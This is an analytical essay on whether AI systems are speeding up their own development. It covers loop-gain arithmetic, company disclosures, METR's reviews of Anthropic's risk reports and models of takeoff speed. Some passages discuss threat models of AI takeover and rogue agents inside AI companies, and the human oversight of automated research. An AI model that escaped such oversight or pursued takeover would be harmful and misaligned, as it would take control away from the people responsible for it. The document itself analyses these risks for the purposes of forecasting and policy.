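AI companies already hold many of the numbers needed to tell a weak loop from a strong one held back by rising difficulty. Some outsiders can see more of these numbers than others.

The public sees released models and what companies choose to publish, which now includes a fair amount about how they use AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists what Anthropic has reported: staff productivity, AI's role in development, the resources used, and people's ability to oversee agents and step in. OpenAI has reported similar figures, along with how fast its researchers run experiments.

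Customers can run the released models but can't reproduce what happens inside the company. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute on their AI as outsiders do. Government testers depend on what companies send them. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

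METR saw far more than any of these groups, but it can't publish most of the evidence that persuaded it. Even Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, so companies would have to collect some of the missing numbers before they could disclose them.

### The numbers behind loop gain

Cunningham and colleagues listed data that companies could feasibly share. They think the biggest unknowns are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside companies, how research spending is split among people, compute and data, and how much AI contributes directly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that also cover how well people can oversee automated research. The table combines the most relevant items from both.

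| If companies published | Outsiders could estimate | What outsiders have now |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for each model since 2024 | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing | Estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year |
| Efficiency gains at several sizes of training run | How much of that growth depends on having more chips | A few estimates for pretraining |
| Spending on staff, experiments and AI use | How fast research effort is growing, and so how quickly research is getting harder | Rough figures for staff and experiments, almost nothing for AI use |
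| The share of technical advances that came from AI | How much AI adds to research | Mostly self-reports and counts of code |
| How researchers divide their time | Which human tasks are holding up the work | Scattered interviews |
| Which important decisions AI makes, and what it may do without approval | How close the company is to full automation | General statements by companies |

Spending figures would probably be the most useful. Suppose a company reported that 30 percent of its research spending went on staff, 60 percent on experiments and 10 percent on running AI for research. Over the year, its staff doubled, its experimental compute grew 3.3-fold and its AI use grew 20-fold. Cunningham and colleagues show that research effort grows at the average of the three inputs' logarithmic growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. In this case, effort would have grown 3.4-fold.

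If the company also reported that its algorithmic efficiency had tripled, the return to research would be about 0.9. If efficiency had grown tenfold, the return would be 1.9. Someone who didn't know about the AI use would estimate that effort had grown only 2.8-fold, and in the case where efficiency tripled, they would calculate a return of 1.07 instead of 0.9.

The 10 percent spent on AI also gives a rough estimate of the feedback. If a company divides its budget sensibly, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, so 1 percent more AI labour would add 0.1 percent to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates implying that each extra ECI point makes the same amount of AI computing 16 to 35 percent more productive. One point would therefore add roughly 1.5 to 3 percent to this company's research effort. When the return to research is 1, the loop needs about 15 percent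 per point to sustain itself, so its gain would be only 0.1 to 0.2.

By the same calculation, the gain couldn't reach 1 until AI use took up at least half of research spending. The share can therefore help check what staff report. If AI raised research productivity by 9 percent per point, as the polls at Anthropic implied, AI use should account for between 30 and 60 percent of the research budget. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that the true share is still low compared with the shares spent on staff and experiments.

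A published share of 5 percent would therefore mean either that the staff were too optimistic or that AI was worth much more than the company was spending on it. The second is quite possible, since OpenAI increased the share of research compute going to AI coding 100-fold in six months, which suggests it hadn't already settled on the right amount. The estimates of what an ECI point is worth also rest on work from 2023. The share would be good evidence only after spending had stopped changing so quickly.

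Total research spending would be simpler to publish, but outsiders would need to adjust it for changes in prices. A given amount of computing gets cheaper over time while wages don't, and no standard price index fits that mixture. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish their own index.

They also suggest an easier substitute for randomised experiments on labour and compute. A company could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If the two are strict complements, managers should answer that doubling either one alone would add nothing. If each matters equally and can partly replace the other, doubling either alone would add about 41 percent. Managers could easily be wrong, as the developers in METR's study were about their own speed, but they know more about the bottlenecks than anyone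 who has published an estimate.

### Signs of full automation

Several of the metrics that Chan and colleagues want companies to track would help show how close a company is to full automation, which loop gain doesn't measure. These include how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and what AI systems have permission to do. If researchers went from spending most of their week writing code to spending it checking results, AI would have taken over the coding but people would still be validating the work. If the time spent checking then fell too, either AI would have taken over validation or people would have stopped doing it properly.

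Those two possibilities are hard to distinguish using time records alone, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. They would worry, for example, if AI made more high-stakes decisions while people found more defects in its work.

Another proposed measure is capital's share of research spending, which should rise as machines replace people. But the share also rises if a company buys more chips for its human researchers. Headcount could miss automation, since a company could automate research and keep everyone on.

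Chan and colleagues think governments should collect some of these figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. A total would suit the case Burtsev described, in which two laboratories together sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. With so few frontier companies, though, a total would not fully protect secrets. If three companies report, each can subtract its own figure and learn the sum for the other two.

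### Where companies draw the line

Companies define the event in their own safety policies. Anthropic's threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest rate previously sustained and AI is plausibly the cause. This threshold measures the pace of progress, so it isn't equivalent to either full automation or self-sustaining acceleration.

A loop with a gain well below 1 could meet the threshold. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally, doubling the pace of overall progress means tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. A settled loop would do that at a gain of about two-thirds. A loop with a gain above 1 could also stay under the threshold for a long time. In the earlier example, the gain is 1.2 and the first tripling of efficiency takes a year. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate and initially contributes half of all progress, the pace of overall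 progress takes about 3.4 years to double, although the acceleration is self-sustaining from the start.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model counts as "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. "Critical" means that AI can fully automate AI research. As evidence of this, OpenAI would accept either an agent that is better than human research scientists or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months.

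Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework separates the two ideas more clearly. One level applies when AI has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates. The other applies when AI could, at a similar total cost, do the work of any Google team that improves AI, which is close to what Cunningham and colleagues call R&D automatability.

None of the three companies defines a threshold by whether better AI keeps speeding up progress when staff and chips stay fixed. That is understandable, since the pace of progress is easier to measure than that effect. But it means that a company's announcement that it has or hasn't crossed its threshold doesn't settle whether the loop has closed in that sense. *Comprehension Audits* adds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what level of its productivity and automation metrics would lead it to impose any limits.

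### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic publishes risk reports that include a section on automated research, and METR has reviewed that section twice. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. The available tests had become too easy for its models, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains.

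METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because it was small, its questions were too coarse and people are poor judges of such things. Sample size alone is a serious problem. If 16 randomly chosen people all answer no to a question, as many as 17 percent of their colleagues might still answer yes (at 95 percent confidence). Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a no when it summarised the results.

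METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. A company that watches only for full automation could miss a loop that is already speeding up while people are still part of it.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, relying on its own tests of the model and on the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key area of research. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. The lack of reports is weak support, since a company might well not announce that it had done this.

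The second report came out in August and covered events up to 15 July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the report but hadn't.

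In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read the private version during its assessment and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right. If the estimate had a standard error of only 0.3, there would be a 46 percent chance that the true figure was above 2. The public wording was defensible as a summary of Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close the company thought it was to its own threshold.

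In its published review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by then.

Anthropic changed its public position within days of that review. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company, which was preparing to sell shares, had said in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model didn't meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, it filed another amendment to the prospectus, saying that it had now met the threshold.

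Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card was about one model, while Anthropic based the filing on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. But this makes the determination very hard to check. Outsiders can test Mythos 5.2, but not a forecast about a model that doesn't exist yet, and Anthropic redacted the details of its forecasts from METR's report.

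### Reasons to shade the numbers

A company has reasons to exaggerate the loop. Investors may pay more for a business whose product helps build its own successor, and ambitious researchers want to work where progress is fastest. It also has reasons to play the loop down. Crossing a threshold can bring in regulators and may oblige the company to take precautions promised in its own policy. Mowshowitz expects companies to change such thresholds once they cross them.

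Anthropic's record fits both motives. Its miscounted answer in February and its wording in August were reassuring, but in a November filing it told investors that the line had been crossed. The record also fits a simpler explanation, that the models improved and METR's findings changed the company's mind. Because a company can be sued over a misleading prospectus, it has a reason to be accurate, but perhaps a stronger reason to mention anything investors might later complain they weren't told.

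Given these motives, I'd expect — and any outsider should expect — survey answers and judgements about thresholds to bend more easily than accounts.

Spending on staff, experiments and AI use produces invoices that an auditor can check, although a company would still have some freedom over what it counts as research.

The motive to redact, by contrast, depends on what rivals could learn. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic redact anything or veto publication, but Anthropic removed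 nothing.

Only the November assessment of how fast Anthropic was moving was heavily redacted. This supports the company's explanation that it was protecting commercial secrets, since a company that mainly wanted to hide embarrassing findings would have had reason to redact the misalignment reviews too. The comparison is imperfect because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and had much less to reveal.

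Some of the requested numbers would reveal more to rivals than others. A breakdown of experimental compute by research area could show where the gains are coming from. A single growth rate for algorithmic efficiency would show how fast Anthropic is moving without revealing its methods, though it might still push rivals to hurry. Companies could also publish figures a year late, when they would be less useful to competitors. Economists could still use them to estimate how hard research is getting, but a year is a long delay if the figures are meant to serve as a warning.

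### Forcing companies to open up

All access so far has been voluntary, but some politicians and writers want to make it mandatory. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should see METR's full report. A discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place evaluators inside AI companies.

A British parliamentary committee has already asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to the company on 27 November, and Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, repeated the company's reason for the redactions and called the difficulty of verifying METR's work a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

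Byrne replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He argued that a good reason not to publish something isn't a reason to keep it from a committee that would hold it in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne answers White's objection about what other developers might learn, but the risk of a leak remains. Every extra reader adds to that risk, and if the redacted methods would speed up other companies, a leak could cause the faster race that the committee is worried about.

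Forcing companies to disclose information could also discourage them from measuring or inviting scrutiny. Anthropic is facing these demands because it let METR assess it and METR published what it could. A rival that had never allowed an assessment would have no report to demand. If only the most open company were subpoenaed, others might decide it is safer to keep fewer records and turn evaluators away. Rules that applied to every frontier company would avoid penalising the one that cooperated.

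Disclosures would also be hard to interpret without expertise. METR's team spent eleven weeks with the evidence, could question the researchers who produced it, and still disagreed about the answer. A committee with the same document would be in a weaker position unless it had technical staff.

A subpoena also mostly produces documents that already exist. It could reveal training compute, spending and internal estimates of efficiency, which would narrow the range of estimates for how hard research is getting. But it wouldn't create a trial in which some teams use last year's model and others use this year's. Evaluators based permanently inside a company could ask for such a trial and repeat it with each new model, if the law gave them the power to request new data as well as read old files.

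## What does quiet progress show about takeoff speed?

Quiet progress is a period in which measured progress shows no clear acceleration. Public measures of AI have mostly fit this pattern, apart from a bend in 2024. Quiet progress is evidence against a fast takeoff only if a fast takeoff would give some warning, and people have disagreed about whether it would since at least 2008. Even so, people often take quiet progress as a sign that takeoff will be slow.

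### Flatline, explosion or gradual climb

That year, as MinibearRex recounts, Yudkowsky argued that recursive self-improvement should either stall or explode. An outcome in between would require returns to diminish at almost exactly the right rate. Until AI can improve itself, people do nearly all the research, so this theory predicts ordinary progress and then a sudden break from that trend. It doesn't require progress to speed up a year or two beforehand.

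The theory makes it very unlikely that there would be a long middle period in which AI does much of the research but progress stays at a human pace. Early 2026 looked rather like such a period. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by May, while the best public ECI score kept rising in a straight line. The middle is wider than Yudkowsky thought because companies keep hiring people and buying chips, which can keep progress steady at any loop gain below 1.

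Yudkowsky wrote in *Hard Takeoff* that jumps, bottlenecks and insights make it impossible to predict the course of a hard takeoff quantitatively. One reader asked how he could then call a soft takeoff unlikely. The objection is fair, since calling a gradual rise unlikely is itself a claim about the course of takeoff.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the subject, expected AI to improve gradually. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he points out that living things and industrial economies improve through many small changes, and he expects the same of intelligence. On this view, no single discovery should set off an intelligence explosion, and AI should make a long series of modest gains in the years before it overtakes people.

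Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also expected a gradual rise, but a much more dramatic one. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the real thing, so the worse version will come first. In his view, an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his testable forecast that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

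Doubling in four years means growing by 19 percent a year, and the world economy grows by about 3 percent. By this definition, takeoff hasn't started, so nobody can yet tell whether it will be slow.

Christiano's slow takeoff should also be hard to miss, because it requires years of extraordinary growth before the fastest phase, while Yudkowsky's theory allows the economy to look normal until the end. If the economy still looks normal when AI is close to transforming it, that counts against Christiano's slow takeoff more than against a fast one. Before that point, the two theories lead to nearly the same forecasts. Yudkowsky has remarked that he and Christiano would both forecast the near future by extending straight-line trends for as long as those trends lasted.

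People also tend to confuse speed with smoothness. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that a discontinuity needs a switch to a new kind of growth, while a single smooth curve can produce a fast takeoff if it is steep enough. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, which is steep even though its height doesn't jump suddenly from one millimetre to the next. It discusses Tom Davidson's forecast that AI would go from being able to do 20 percent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within another year.

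Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that in November Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. If AI transformed the economy on that schedule, there would be no time for the four-year doubling he once expected to come first.

### How long a runaway loop can look ordinary

A loop that is already sustaining its own acceleration can look ordinary for years. Imagine a laboratory with a fixed number of people and chips, whose algorithmic efficiency is tripling every year at the start. Let the growth rate rise in proportion to A^0.1, so that each doubling of efficiency raises it by 7 percent. If β is 1, this is a loop gain of 1.1. The growth rate after t years is then:

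g(t) = g(0) / (1 − 0.11t)

Growth is 12 percent faster after one year than at the start, and 28 percent faster after two years. The growth rate takes 4.6 years to double, which is half the 9.1 years the formula takes to reach infinity. The next doubling takes 2.3 years, and the one after that takes just over one year.

Real estimates of algorithmic progress are far too rough to show the early part of this speed-up. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate progress at 3.5-fold a year, while an estimate for pretraining alone is threefold. As growth rates, these differ by 14 percent, which is more than the loop's speed-up in its first year. Published estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, a difference in growth rate of nearly a factor of 6. The range that METR considered plausible for Anthropic's acceleration, 1.3 to 3, is also much wider than a change of 12 or 28 percent.

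Capability scores would do little better. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the ECI, so two years of ordinary growth would add 14.3 points and two years of the runaway loop would add 16.1. The 1.8-point difference is smaller than the margin of error for one recent model, about 3 points either way. An observer would have to wait two and a half years for the gap to reach 3 points, even if they knew exactly what the scores would have been without the acceleration and nobody bought chips in the meantime.

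A stronger loop would be detectable sooner. If the exponent were 0.5 instead of 0.1, growth would double within eleven months and the asymptote would arrive in under two years. Quiet progress is therefore good evidence that no loop this strong has been running for long, but it does little to rule out a loop with a gain only slightly above 1.

### A doubling that fades

An observer can also mistake a one-time speedup for a takeoff. In a second hypothetical laboratory, λ and β are both 0.5 and staff numbers triple every year, so efficiency triples too. AI then makes everyone four times as productive overnight, but its help never increases after that. The rate of progress doubles at once, because the square root of 4 is 2, and then falls as the easy ideas run out. The table compares the rates of progress in the two laboratories, with 1 meaning that efficiency triples every year.

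| Time | Growth rate with a self-sustaining loop | Growth rate with a one-off fourfold uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 years | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 8 years | 8.3 | 1.0 |

For the first 21 months, the laboratory with the one-off boost grows faster, so anyone judging by pace alone would mistake its progress for the start of a takeoff. The boost eventually makes its efficiency four times what it would have been, which puts the laboratory permanently about 15 months ahead.

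The two laboratories differ from the start in whether growth is speeding up or slowing down, but this is harder to measure than the pace itself. An observer needs at least two good estimates of the pace from different times, and the change between them must be larger than the errors in both. METR's one year of data on Anthropic's faster pace wasn't enough for that.

### Growth spurts

Real uplift is unlikely to be a single jump or to rise smoothly forever. To show how uneven help from AI can produce a temporary growth spurt, Cunningham and colleagues model two algorithms that a company needs to run. AI improves only the second. If the compute costs of the two add up, overall efficiency is:

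1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

As A₂ grows, the compute it needs shrinks towards zero, so the first algorithm accounts for almost all the compute and further improvements to A₂ hardly matter.

For example, suppose the second algorithm uses 90 percent of the compute at first. AI makes it 3 times as efficient in the first year, then improves it by further factors of 9, 27 and 81 in the next three years. Overall efficiency rises by factors of 2.5, 3 and 1.3 in the first three years, and by only 1 percent in the fourth. An outsider would see progress speed up a little and then nearly stop, even though the researchers working on the second algorithm saw their progress accelerate for all four years.

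Cunningham and colleagues suggest tracking which kinds of algorithm AI is helping with most, which would help show whether a burst of progress is likely to last.

So the end of a spurt isn't good evidence that takeoff will be slow. In the example, progress stalls because AI can't improve the first algorithm. If a later model can, the stall ends, and the company will already have an extremely efficient second algorithm. Spurts with different causes could also overlap and look like a fairly straight line.

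### How much should quiet progress change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule can quantify how much quiet progress should change a belief about takeoff speed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that takeoff will be fast, then observes a few years of quiet progress. The size of the update depends on how likely that progress was if takeoff will be fast and how likely it was if not. The table uses three values for the first likelihood and 95 percent for the likelihood if takeoff will not be fast.

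| Chance of quiet progress if takeoff will be fast | Belief in fast takeoff after quiet progress | Belief in fast takeoff after an acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 27% | 63% |
| 20% | 8% | 87% |
| 0% | 0% | 90% |

In the first row, quiet progress is only slightly less likely if takeoff will be fast than if it won't, so the probability of a fast takeoff falls from 30 percent to 27. In the second row, most fast takeoffs would have begun with a visible speed-up, so the same quiet years lower the probability to 8 percent. Quiet progress refutes a theory only if the theory rules it out.

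Yudkowsky's 2008 theory belongs near the first row, or even above it, while people do most of the research. The second row is for theories in which AI's help is already enough for the loop to run away, with a gain well above 1. The quiet years up to 2025 are a weak test of even those theories, because AI was giving researchers little help then. Steady progress is more informative if AI was doing a large share of the research throughout the period.

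Not every quiet year is new evidence, either. A theory in which nothing dramatic happens until AI can do all the research predicts quiet progress in each year before then, so ten quiet years are no more surprising than one.

The last column shows that an acceleration can be much stronger evidence than its absence. But this depends on the 95 percent figure, which assumes that progress rarely speeds up for other reasons. That figure may be too high, because the bend in 2024 probably had another cause. And if the main alternative is Christiano's slow takeoff, quiet progress should be less likely under it. At 70 percent instead of 95, quiet years would raise the belief in the table's first row from 30 percent to 33, and an acceleration would lower it to 22.

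Forecasters at the AI Futures Project had an experience in 2026 similar to the one in the table's last column. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and the forecasters took this to mean that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4 percent chance. All of them now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress.

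That is a large change from one report, but an observation that had a 4 percent chance should change people's minds. It may also mean something is wrong with the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but couldn't reach strong conclusions about where it was.

### How fast can the loop turn?

Efficiency has risen continuously in the examples so far, but in practice a company has to build a better model before that model can help with anything, so improvements arrive in steps. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that the length of those steps, called the generation time, determines whether growth can go to infinity.

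In the standard equation, dA/dt = kA^r, growth is exponential when r is 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date when r is even slightly above 1. This makes it look as if any growth faster than exponential must end in a vertical line. Ord gives a counterexample:

dA/dt = A · log(A)

Here A grows ever faster and eventually overtakes every exponential, but it stays finite at every date. With a continuous equation, only a narrow set of curves behaves like this. If improvements arrive in steps that can't get shorter than some minimum, every faster-than-exponential curve stays finite, because only a finite number of steps fits into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

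The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which the steps do shrink. AIs working as researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ...), by which point computers would be infinitely fast.

Suppose instead that designing and making a new chip always takes at least three months. The first four doublings still take 3.75 years altogether, but after that speed doubles four times a year, a 16-fold annual increase. That growth would be extremely fast, but it is a steady exponential with no asymptote.

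The same change affects the laboratory whose growth rate rises as A^0.1. In the continuous version, growth in the second half of the ninth year is about 32 times as fast as at the start, and A is weeks from becoming infinite. If the laboratory instead built a new model every six months, with its researchers working at a fixed rate in between, growth in that half-year would be only about 8 times as fast as at the start. The two versions would be almost impossible to tell apart in the first two years.

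Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely. In his sketch of what might follow, progress starts as an exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. Once generation times reach their minimum, progress settles into a much faster exponential, and it eventually levels off near some limit. An observer would see quiet progress in the first phase, and also in the third if their records began after the growth rate stopped climbing.

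Measuring how long each cycle of the loop takes would help outsiders judge takeoff speed. Ord suggests requiring companies to report these generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If a company went from a new pretrained model every six months to one every six weeks, outsiders would have an early sign of a faster takeoff, even if each model was a smaller improvement than before. A company whose generation time had stopped falling might still be improving very fast, but its progress wouldn't be on course to become infinite in a finite time.

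A capability measure can also shoot upwards without anything dramatic happening. As an AI system's mistakes on a set of tasks fall to zero, its average time between failures goes to infinity, but its success rate only rises to 100 percent. Ord points out that METR's time horizon is somewhat like a time between failures, so even an infinite horizon would mean only that AI had mastered the kinds of tasks in the test.

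A takeoff can also be dangerous without a curve that bends upwards forever. If AI simply made everything happen ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress, and the curve would keep the same shape but be compressed in time.

### What happens if AI takes over all the research?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, tries to estimate how fast things would go after full automation. In its scenario, a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which means 900 times as much research labour. The stock of chips stays fixed. Three quantities then determine the outcome:

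| Quantity | Range | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times, median 8 | How fast progress is on the first day |
| Return to software research, r | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Whether progress then speeds up or slows down |
| Distance to the limits of software | A further million-fold to 10^16-fold gain in efficiency | How long it can go on |

Forethought ran many simulations with values drawn from these ranges. They gave about a 60 percent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. A factor of 30 seemed out of reach without a radically new approach to AI. Forethought calls the analysis a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers.

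In a typical case, most of the speed comes from the initial jump. Forethought assumes that about half of past progress came from software and half from more compute. If software improves eight times as fast and compute stops growing, overall progress is four times as fast. A company could then make four years of progress in one year, even if the pace never rose again. Runaway feedback adds less because r falls steadily towards zero as software approaches its limits. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to those limits, and each doubling then takes longer than the last.

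The initial speed-up is an informed guess. Five AI researchers gave estimates of the speed-up in overall progress that ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. In separate interviews, researchers thought their progress would be 40 percent slower with a tenth of the compute. Forethought also treats labour and compute as partial substitutes. If they were strict complements, 900 times the labour would achieve very little on the same chips.

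This kind of takeoff could easily follow years of quiet progress, because most of the speed-up comes from automating the last few tasks. If AI did its share of the research instantly and people did the rest, they would get through twice as much with half the work automated, 10 times as much at 90 percent and 100 times as much at 99 percent. Forethought's median, in which 900 times the labour makes software progress 8 times as fast, implies an exponent for labour of about 0.3. Software progress would therefore be only 1.2 times as fast with half the work automated, twice as fast at 90 percent and four times as fast at 99 percent.

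An outside observer would learn more from knowing which tasks people were still doing, and whether any of them looked likely to stay hard to automate for long, than from measuring the speed-up so far. Someone who saw a 20 percent speed-up at the halfway point might reasonably call it noise or conclude that automation doesn't do much.

### Extrapolating from 2026

Forecasters could extrapolate from METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Cotra argues that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

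The "if" matters because very different rates of progress could follow a doubling of the pace. The table shows how much progress the next twelve months would bring in four cases.

| What happens to a pace that is now double | Progress in the next year, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|
| It fades, as after the one-off uplift | 1.6 |
| It stays the same | 2 |
| It doubles every six months | 4.3 |
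| It doubles every three months | 10.8 |

For Cotra's extrapolation to hold, progress would have to look something like the lower half of the table, with uplift rising fast enough to more than offset rising difficulty for most of the year. She reckons that uplift has to keep growing just to hold the pace at double, so even the second row requires AI to become more useful at a good rate. Naam, who thinks the loop is several times too weak to sustain itself, would expect roughly the first row.

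Some forecasts depend less on compounding. Lifland and colleagues found that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027 even if the recent pace merely continued. Extrapolating the growth in self-reported uplift instead gave a date of mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched METR's finding, the median was February 2027. That date moved later when they also assumed that AI had sped up progress only 1.2-fold in May, because the speed-up would then have grown more slowly than in a typical run. The forecast therefore depends on the history of the acceleration as well as its current size, and that history is short and mostly secret.

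A shortage of chips could also stop the compounding. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that extra chips for experiments probably drove part of Anthropic's acceleration. Anyone extending the curve would have to assume that the company can keep adding them. METR saw no clear bottleneck ahead, though Anthropic redacted its analysis, as Mowshowitz notes.

The step from AI research to superintelligence needs a separate argument. Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Tadepalli replies that METR measured only how much AI speeds up AI research. Many people with longer forecasts accept that AI may automate that field soon, but expect progress elsewhere to be held up until companies collect data on work whose results are hard to check. A lawyer's or manager's judgement may take years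 to learn from experience, however quickly algorithms improve. Anyone who held that view before METR's report could accept all its numbers and still expect a slow takeoff.
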